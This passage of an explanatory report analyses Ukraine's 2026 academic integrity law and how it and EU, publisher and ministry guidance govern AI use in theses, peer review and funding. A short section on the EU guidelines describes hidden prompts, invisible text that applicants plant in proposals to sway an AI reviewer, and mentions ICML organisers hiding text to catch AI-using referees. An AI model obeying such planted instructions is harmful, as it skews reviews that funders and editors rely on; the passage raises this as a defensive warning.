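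Some consequences apply regardless of the institution's list of sanctions. If a violation is found in a published work, the publisher must withdraw the work and publish the reason. The work then no longer counts as a publication in any assessment of its author. This may harm a researcher who needs a certain number of papers for promotion more than a reprimand would.

### How an internal act makes a rule binding

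Article 12 requires each institution to adopt internal acts covering its integrity policy, the requirements for academic works, the powers of authorised bodies and the procedure for reports and appeals. Under Article 22, these acts also set the exclusive list of sanctions for each violation. A university without such a list may be unable to sanction a researcher even after establishing that they hid their use of AI.

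In February 2026, NAQA told institutions to bring their acts into line with the Law by 31 July. Not all of them met the deadline. A draft act of the Kyiv National University of Construction and Architecture from August still had blanks for the approval dates. Failing to build an integrity system is an institutional violation, and the penalties include loss of accreditation for a study programme.

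A ministry recommendation becomes binding only after the institution's collegial governing body, usually its academic council, adopts it in an internal act and publishes the act. Student bodies must approve any part that affects students. The act should link the rule to a violation in Article 18 and specify a sanction from Article 22.

A university that publishes a journal could, for example, forbid its staff to delegate peer review to AI and punish violations with a one-year ban from the editorial board. That rule would then serve as the assessment requirement needed under Article 30. The university would still have to prove that the referee broke the rule knowingly and that this distorted the assessment.

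An internal act cannot add to the 13 violations, so the ban on naming a chatbot as an author is harder to enforce this way. One alternative is in Yaroslav Mudryi's regulation, under which the commission also hears breaches of university ethics and can then recommend that the rector reprimand or dismiss someone. A university could include AI rules that fit none of the 13 violations in its ethics rules. But nobody can appeal against the commission's recommendation, so this is a poor way to handle serious breaches.

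### Two institutions with AI rules

Ivan Franko State Pedagogical University in Drohobych adopted an AI policy for all staff and students on 26 January 2026. The Institute of Mathematical Machines and Systems Problems adopted its AI regulation on 28 May. The regulation applies to the institute's researchers and doctoral candidates and to authors who submit papers to its journal. The table compares both texts with the October recommendations, which came later.

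| Ministry's rule | Institute | Drohobych university |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authors | Same ban | No one can be the author of a work that a program generated automatically at their request |
| Disclosure through GAIDeT | Own format, with the prompt, the parts affected, the tool, its version and the date | Students must declare AI use and staff must attribute it, in no set format |
| No fabrication with AI | Bans spreading fabricated or falsified data made with AI | Bans using AI to falsify learning results |
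| No AI assessment in peer review | No rule for referees | Advises against AI in reviewing projects, papers and dissertations |
| No AI in decisions on qualifications or funding | Allows AI analysis for management decisions, including on staff, if people check it | Allows automated marking, but staff make the final decision |
| No rejection on a detector's score alone | No rule | No rule |

Both institutions have firm rules on disclosure, which the Law also requires, but few or no rules on referees and AI detectors. They would need to amend their own rules to adopt the ministry's newer ones.

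Advice can become binding when an institution draws on it for its own rules. The institute's regulation cites the ministry's 2025 guidance for universities as one of its sources and defines hallucination in almost the same way. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but the institute's researchers must now follow the regulation.

The institute requires more disclosure than the ministry but allows more uses of AI. Authors must list their AI tools in a separate part of the bibliography and show the prompt that produced an answer, though GAIDeT's co-author Yana Suchikova opposes showing prompts. The institute lets researchers use AI to choose topics, find patterns in data and build mathematical models, none of which is among the ministry's safe scenarios. But the regulation limits AI to tasks that are "not creative", which is hard to reconcile with using it to choose a research topic.

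Clause 3.4.6 goes further than the Law by treating as dishonest any part of a work that was done with the help of AI and not labelled. Read strictly, this could include a paragraph that AI only proofread. The institute may require such a label, but Article 29 covers only generated results, so a researcher punished for not labelling punctuation corrections would have a good case on appeal.

The same clause refers to sanctions "in accordance with the legislation of Ukraine", which in turn refers back to internal acts. Unless another of the institute's acts lists a sanction for undeclared AI use, the institute has a clear rule but no penalty for breaking it. Drohobych refers to both legislation and its own integrity acts, which avoids this problem if those acts list the sanctions.

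Drohobych's rule on authorship is close to wording that Suchikova criticised in an early version of the Law and that parliament left out. The university also allows AI in qualification works, such as degree theses, only where the teacher or the study programme expressly permits it, so a student who declares all use of AI can still break the rules.

### A thesis with an undeclared AI chapter

Taras Bondar, an imaginary doctoral candidate in history, has ChatGPT write his thesis chapter on earlier research. He changes a few sentences and submits the thesis in November 2026 but does not declare that he used AI. A colleague finds the ChatGPT conversation in a shared folder and sends it to the university's authorised body.

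The conversation is much better evidence than a detector's score because the body can compare it with the chapter line by line. Bondar may argue that he rewrote the text or that the declaration is in an accompanying file. If the body rejects his argument, he has violated Article 29.

If the university's internal act lists sanctions for undeclared AI use, the body chooses one. The options in Article 22 range from a warning or integrity classes to expulsion. The sanction must be proportionate, so Bondar should probably receive a lighter one for a literature chapter whose sources are real than for a generated chapter of findings.

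If the university has no such rule, Bondar has still committed a violation, because the definition is in the Law. The university can set up a body to hear the report, but that body will have no listed sanction to apply. The academic council must also have approved the body's procedure, or Bondar can challenge the decision on that ground.

Bondar will probably not receive the degree, whatever the internal act contains, because Article 16 makes any established violation in a thesis a ground for refusing it. The council that examines the thesis decides whether to refuse the degree, but it should wait for a finding, since only an authorised body or person can establish the violation. The Law doesn't specify whether he may rewrite the chapter and try again.

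The outcome changes if the colleague finds the conversation a year after the defence.

| When the violation is found | University with AI sanctions | University without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Refusal of the degree and a listed sanction, possibly expulsion | Refusal of the degree |
| After the award | Bondar keeps the degree but may face a listed sanction if he works there, such as a ban on grant competitions | Bondar keeps the degree and probably faces no sanction |

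A graduate who used AI for one background chapter without declaring it keeps his degree because Article 40 doesn't cover undeclared AI use. He could lose it if the chapter also contained plagiarised text or fabricated findings. Whether he keeps the degree therefore depends more on when the AI use is discovered than on the university's rule. Article 40's limit is defensible for one background chapter, but it would also protect someone who had AI write the whole thesis, provided the content was accurate and original. Parliament could close this gap by allowing revocation when a candidate hid that AI produced the thesis's main results.

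### Kurbatov's warning and the first decisions

Before the Law applied, deputy education minister Denys Kurbatov called it a significant step forward but expected problems. In Interfax-Ukraine's April interview report, *Dpty Minister Kurbatov warns of potential implementation hurdles for academic integrity law* (2026), he objected that its provisions apply only from a certain date. He said everything before that date "seemingly did not exist", although many problems remained. He also doubted that any law could change people who had grown up seeing dishonesty as a version of the norm.

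Kurbatov's point about dates is only partly right. The Law entered into force on 1 February 2026, but its rules did not apply until 31 July. Under its transitional provisions, institutions use the new procedure for reports of violations committed before February, but they can impose only the liability that the law provided when the violation took place. They must judge an old thesis by the requirements in force on the day of its defence. Plagiarism from 2015 can therefore still lead to a case. His objection is stronger for AI, because a university cannot apply Article 29 to a chapter generated in 2024.

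The limit is fair to researchers, who could not have followed a rule that did not exist, but it also means the Law will not apply to undeclared AI use from the first three years after ChatGPT's release.

The Law's supporters do not seem to have answered Kurbatov directly. NAQA had argued for the Law when parliament adopted it, calling it a landmark step for the quality, transparency and credibility of education and research. By October, Kurbatov was emphasising clear procedures. Волошин quoted him as wanting universities and the members of examining councils to share responsibility with the candidate.

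Most decisions since 31 July have been about procedure. Коваленко reported that, under the Cabinet's September resolution, if someone reports a violation while a person's academic title is under consideration, the report goes back to the institution, which must resolve it first. A procedure for revoking higher-education degrees followed, according to ЮРЛІГА's *З 23 вересня діє порядок позбавлення ступеня вищої освіти за академічні порушення*. It too covers only plagiarism, fabrication and falsification.

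At a meeting on 7 October, the education ministry's attestation board stripped three people of their degrees and, as Коваленко reported, confirmed 200 new ones. For-UA's *Завідувачка катедри та проректор втратили наукові ступені через академічний плагіат* (2026) gave plagiarism as the reason in all three cases. NAQA had sent the board two of the cases, against a head of department in Kharkiv and a vice-rector in Vinnytsia. Both complaints were probably filed before February, because NAQA is finishing such complaints under the old procedure and now otherwise hears only appeals.

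Degrees are rarely revoked. Interfax-Ukraine reported that 10 people had lost their degrees the year before after NAQA's ethics committee confirmed plagiarism. Kurbatov conceded that this was a small number among thousands but thought the revocations had made universities and councils more careful.

No decision under Article 29 on undeclared AI use seems to be public yet. A university that received a report on the day the Law began to apply has until the end of January 2027 to rule on it. In February, the Cabinet must report to parliament on how the Law is working.

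## How the rules compare with those of the EU and publishers

A university or journal adding AI rules to its internal regulations can also draw on two documents comparable to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's text, both published within a week of it. The European Commission published the fourth version of its living guidelines on generative AI in research on 16 October 2026. COPE, the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), the Open Access Scholarly Publishing Association (OASPA) and the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) published the fifth version of the *Principles of Transparency and Best Practice in Scholarly Publishing* on 29 October.

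### The EU living guidelines

The EU's living guidelines on generative AI in research first appeared in 2024 and come from a forum of national governments, the European Commission and research organisations. The Commission describes the October version as the most comprehensive update so far in its news notice about the revision, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026).

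The guidelines are non-binding, and laws, institutional policies and funders' requirements take precedence over them. The European Commission presents the recommendations as existing standards of research integrity applied to AI, and not as new requirements. It bases them on four principles:

- Researchers should always consider whether AI is the right tool for the task.
- Accountability remains with the users and their institutions.
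- Confidentiality is non-negotiable.
- Transparency and disclosure are necessary for trust.

The third version, from May 2026, gives detailed advice, which Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv has published in Ukrainian. The October revision expanded the guidance on peer review and funding proposals, so some details below may have changed.

Researchers must check AI output for bias, false references and inaccurate summaries. They should report any tool that substantially affected the work, and keep unpublished or sensitive material out of external systems unless they have a guarantee that nobody will reuse the material. They should also avoid substantial use of AI in work that affects other researchers, such as peer review.

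Research organisations should train their staff, find out where they use AI and let them disclose it without fear of negative consequences. Where possible, organisations should also provide AI tools that they run themselves or control in the cloud, so that researchers can upload their data safely.

Funders may use generative AI to improve their internal processes but not to evaluate the scientific content of proposals. They should ask applicants to declare substantial use. They should also watch for hidden prompts, which are instructions an applicant hides in a document, for example as invisible text, to influence an AI system that reads it.

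### What the Commission says about agents

The October version adds guidance on AI agents. The Commission's notice explains that their greater autonomy makes oversight, accountability and reliability more important.

The European Commission also accepts that AI could become "a fundamental partner or tool in the research process", and points to recent mathematical problems that AI solved or helped to solve. That phrase describes OpenAI's proofs better than the Ukrainian ministry's "auxiliary tool". The Commission still holds people and their institutions accountable, not the software.

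The ministry's announcement does not mention AI agents. Its April 2026 guidance on agents covers risk assessment, technical controls and human oversight, but it was not written for laboratories.

A Ukrainian institute could fill the gap with the duties proposed in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026). Under these duties, scientists should oversee their agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research from other scientists and the public. The paper leaves the duty to monitor and audit an agent's performance for future work. This part of oversight is difficult because a researcher can't watch every step of an agent that runs for days.

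### The principles for journals

The DOAJ, COPE, OASPA and WAME principles cover how a journal operates and what it discloses about itself. Коваленко summarised the fifth version for Ukrainian readers and said its most noticeable changes concerned AI.

Journals must now set rules for authors' use of AI. Authors may use it to generate or edit text, but it cannot be an author. Reviewers and editors must openly declare any AI they use to check manuscripts or prepare reviews. The principles also recommend that journals disclose their policies on access to their content for training AI models.

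Much of the revision has little to do with AI. For example, journals must not reward editors for the number of papers they accept. Each journal must also identify its official website, because fraudsters copy the names and appearance of legitimate journals. Коваленко also reported that some countries are beginning to link journals' rankings to their compliance with the principles, which would give editors a strong reason to follow a voluntary standard.

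The table compares the three documents. The EU column follows the third version except in the row on agents. A dash means that Коваленко reported no specific AI rule.

| Issue | Ukrainian recommendations | EU living guidelines | Journal principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | AI cannot be an author | AI cannot be an author or co-author | AI cannot be an author |
| Disclosure | Researchers list delegated tasks using GAIDeT | Researchers report substantial use | Journals set rules for authors; reviewers and editors declare their use |
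| Fabrication | No fabrication with AI | No fabricated, falsified or plagiarised content | – |
| Manuscript review | No delegation of the expert assessment | No substantial use of AI | Reviewers and editors declare AI use |
| Funding decisions | No involvement of AI | No AI evaluation of scientific content; internal processes may use AI | – |
| Detectors | No rejection on detector results alone | Transparency and human control when AI checks for misconduct | Declaration of AI used to check manuscripts |
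| Confidential data | Reviewers protect manuscripts; institutions write policies on personal data | No uploads to external tools without a guarantee against reuse | – |
| AI agents | Not in the announcement | New guidance in the fourth version | – |

### Where the differences matter

The journal principles allow an author to use an introduction drafted by a chatbot if the author checks and declares it. The ministry's recommendations neither ban this nor include it among the safe scenarios. A Ukrainian journal that adopts both documents should say which approach it follows.

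**Disclosure.** The EU guidelines set the threshold for disclosure at substantial use of AI. This can include reviewing literature, interpreting data or developing a hypothesis, but not basic editorial support. The ministry uses a taxonomy, GAIDeT, which lists proofreading as a task. The EU threshold is easier to apply to minor corrections, but GAIDeT is more useful once an author has decided to disclose, because it specifies what the AI did.

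The EU guidelines also call for information that a standard GAIDeT declaration does not include. Under the guidelines, researchers should discuss a tool's limitations, including possible bias, and take into account that the same prompt can produce different results. They should also publish prompts and outputs where appropriate, though GAIDeT's co-author Yana Suchikova opposes making this a general requirement. The two sides agree on stigma, and the EU guidelines cite an article by Suchikova and her GAIDeT colleague Natalia Tsybuliak when they urge organisations not to let disclosure count against researchers.

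**Peer review.** Under the EU guidelines, a referee should not have AI summarise a manuscript, because analysing a paper's main points counts as substantial use. Looking up background information or an unfamiliar concept does not. The ministry's announcement leaves open whether referees may use AI for summaries. Neither the announcement nor the third version of the EU guidelines separately requires referees to declare the smaller uses. The journal principles do, which would help editors judge a report.

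The EU guidelines would probably let funders use software for formal checks of proposals, as an internal process. It is unclear whether the ministry's ban allows such checks. The EU guidelines would probably not let funders use software to screen proposals for scientific promise, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does. Ukraine's National Research Foundation could adopt this distinction unchanged.

The EU also has difficulty finding out how evaluators use AI. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, published on 30 October 2026, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve its records and strengthen accountability and transparency when outside experts use AI to evaluate projects for EU funds. A Ukrainian funder will need similar records to know whether its reviewers obey a ban.

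The warning about hidden prompts is also worth copying, even where AI is completely banned from funding decisions, because a reviewer who secretly pastes a proposal into a chatbot may also paste the applicant's concealed instructions. ICML's organisers relied on the same weakness when they hid text in papers to catch referees using AI.

The ministry's main addition is its limit on AI-text detectors. Neither the third EU version nor Коваленко's summary of the journal principles includes a rule against rejecting a paper on a detector's result alone. The journal principles may still require editors to declare that they use a detector, since running one is arguably using AI to check manuscripts. The two rules together would protect authors better than either one alone, because authors can hardly contest a score they don't know exists.

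**Confidential data.** A rule against uploading manuscripts or patient records is easier to obey if the institution offers an alternative. The EU guidelines therefore recommend tools under the institution's own control, with adequate cybersecurity. A small Ukrainian institute may not be able to afford to run a capable model, so several institutes might share one. The EU guidelines accept services managed by trusted third parties, including partner research organisations.

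### The EU text in Ukrainian

Ukrainian institutions were circulating the EU guidelines before the ministry published its own text. The repository portal НРАТ drew attention to the third version on 13 May 2026, although it wrongly dated the first to 2019. Besides the Kyiv university's translation, a second Ukrainian translation was online that month. Its table of contents uses цілісність, which suggests wholeness, for "research integrity". The Kyiv translators chose доброчесність, the word in the title of the Law on Academic Integrity, which makes their version easier to use in an institution's internal rules.

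Researchers may also come across *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*, by the European Association of Science Editors. A team at the Kyiv university translated it in a project supported by the National Research Foundation.

The most important rules are the same in the EU and Ukrainian texts: a person is responsible for the work, AI is not an author, nobody may fabricate results, and referees must do their own assessment.

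The differences could still mislead a researcher who reads only one of the texts. A historian who has a chatbot translate a whole article might conclude from the EU guidelines that this is basic support and needs no disclosure, although Article 8(4) of the Law probably requires disclosure. Legislation takes precedence over the guidelines, but a researcher has to know the Ukrainian statute to notice the conflict.

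The third version was also out of date after five months. An institution that refers to "the EU guidelines" in its internal act should name the version and decide who will check for a new one. Otherwise it could discipline a researcher under a rule that the Commission has already changed.

### The argument against lists

In a *Times Higher Education* article that Коваленко summarised, Springer Nature's head of journal policy argues that journals should judge AI use by its risks and by human oversight, because policies built mainly on lists of permitted and forbidden tools quickly become outdated.

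Her best argument is that one tool can do very different jobs. Using a chatbot to make a paragraph easier to read poses little danger to the findings, but if it is used to interpret the data, an error may change the conclusion. A list of permitted and forbidden tools would either allow the riskier use or needlessly ban the safer one. Under a risk-based rule, the amount of checking depends on the job.

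She also argues that the form of the rules affects how honest researchers are about using AI. Some hide it because they fear that disclosure will cast doubt on their work, and others don't know when or how fully to declare it. As a result, AI's influence on the research may not be properly scrutinized. Incompatible rules from universities, funders and publishers make this worse, so she wants consistent requirements from project planning to publication.

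The weakness of this approach is that someone has to assess the risk. An experienced editor can probably tell a harmless use from a dangerous one, but a first-year doctoral candidate may not, and two editors may disagree. The approach also doesn't end the need for revision. The EU guidelines rely on principles, yet the Commission published two new versions in 2026. Publishers keep changing their policies too, and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announced more changes on 2 December.

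In the *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (2026), computing researchers propose a principle called epistemic control, which does not depend on any list. It means that researchers keep the understanding and judgement needed to direct and critically assess their own work. The principle applies to agents as well as chatbots. It would be hard to use as a disciplinary rule, though, because a university would have to prove what a researcher failed to understand when submitting a paper.

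### The argument for refusing AI

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin instead asks whether researchers should use generative AI at all. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) argues that environmental harm, exploited labour, data extraction, surveillance and concentrated power make "ethical" use difficult, if not impossible, and that refusing to use the technology for these reasons is therefore "a valid position".

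The lab makes non-use the default, though it does not claim that every use is harmful. Anyone who wants to use AI has to justify it and should write down their reasons, look for alternatives, including help from colleagues, and consider what skill or learning might be lost. The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise insights. It is more open to using AI to generate code when the researcher has set the design.

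Its scientific argument is that research done with commercial models may become impossible to repeat. Researchers now use these models as measuring instruments, to classify texts and label data, and the company can change a model without explaining how, or withdraw it. A lab that studies AI has a further problem, because it may be using AI to evaluate AI.

This argument applies more to some uses than others. If a model labelled 10,000 interviews, the findings depend on it, but if it wrote a script that the researcher tested and published, other people can still run the script after the model has disappeared. The ethical objections apply in both cases, and disclosure does not answer them.

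Refusing to use AI also disadvantages some researchers more than others. A Ukrainian ecologist who can't afford a translator loses more by giving up ChatGPT than a native English speaker does. In mathematics, a researcher who refused all help from AI would give up a method that has solved problems specialists could not. These disadvantages are good reasons not to require everyone to refuse AI, but they don't make refusal unreasonable as a personal choice.

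The fourth EU version tells researchers to consider whether AI is the best tool, which is a mild form of the lab's question. The ministry's announcement describes what AI may do but does not discuss declining to use it. It does not require anyone to use AI, but a doctoral candidate may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who expects it. A university could protect the choice to decline with one sentence in its internal act.

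### The argument for short prohibitions

A short ban is easy to remember, and a referee doesn't need a risk assessment to understand "do not have AI write your review". Such a ban also suits Ukrainian law, under which a university can punish only conduct that broke a requirement or prohibition already in force. An accused researcher would have much more room to dispute whether they had broken a rule like "use AI in proportion to the risk".

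ICML's experience offers some evidence that rules with fine distinctions are harder to follow than a ban. A larger share of its reviewers admitted breaking the policy that allowed some uses of language models than the one that banned them. However, the two policies prohibited different things, and reviewers who are allowed to use a chatbot have more opportunities to use it in ways that break the rules.

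Bans become outdated when they name products or depend on what software can do. A ban on fabricating data should last, because people could fabricate data before computers existed.

### How far the Ukrainian document is a list

As Мінцифра announced it, the document is largely a list of actions. It names no chatbot that researchers may or may not use, so the Springer Nature objection affects only part of it. The bans on AI authors and fabrication would not need revising if a new kind of model appeared. The ban on involving AI in funding decisions is too broad, which is a separate fault.

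The safe scenarios are more vulnerable to advances in AI. "Preparing program code" may have been a modest task when a chatbot wrote twenty lines at a time, but the phrase arguably covers an agent that also chooses the statistical method and revises the analysis.

For uses on neither list, the document relies on human responsibility and disclosure. That is close to what Springer Nature's policy head recommends, except that the announcement doesn't rank uses by risk. An internal act could add such a ranking by requiring closer checks where an AI error could change the paper's conclusions or harm another person.

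Crossref, where publishers register DOIs for their articles, combines the two approaches in its draft *Member Practices*. The draft lists dos and don'ts with examples, but Crossref warns that they do not cover every situation and expects members to follow their spirit as well. It plans to review them every year. Ukrainian institutions could adopt both the annual review and the clause about spirit, but they should punish researchers only for breaking the written rules, because it is too unclear what someone accused of violating a document's spirit would have to disprove.
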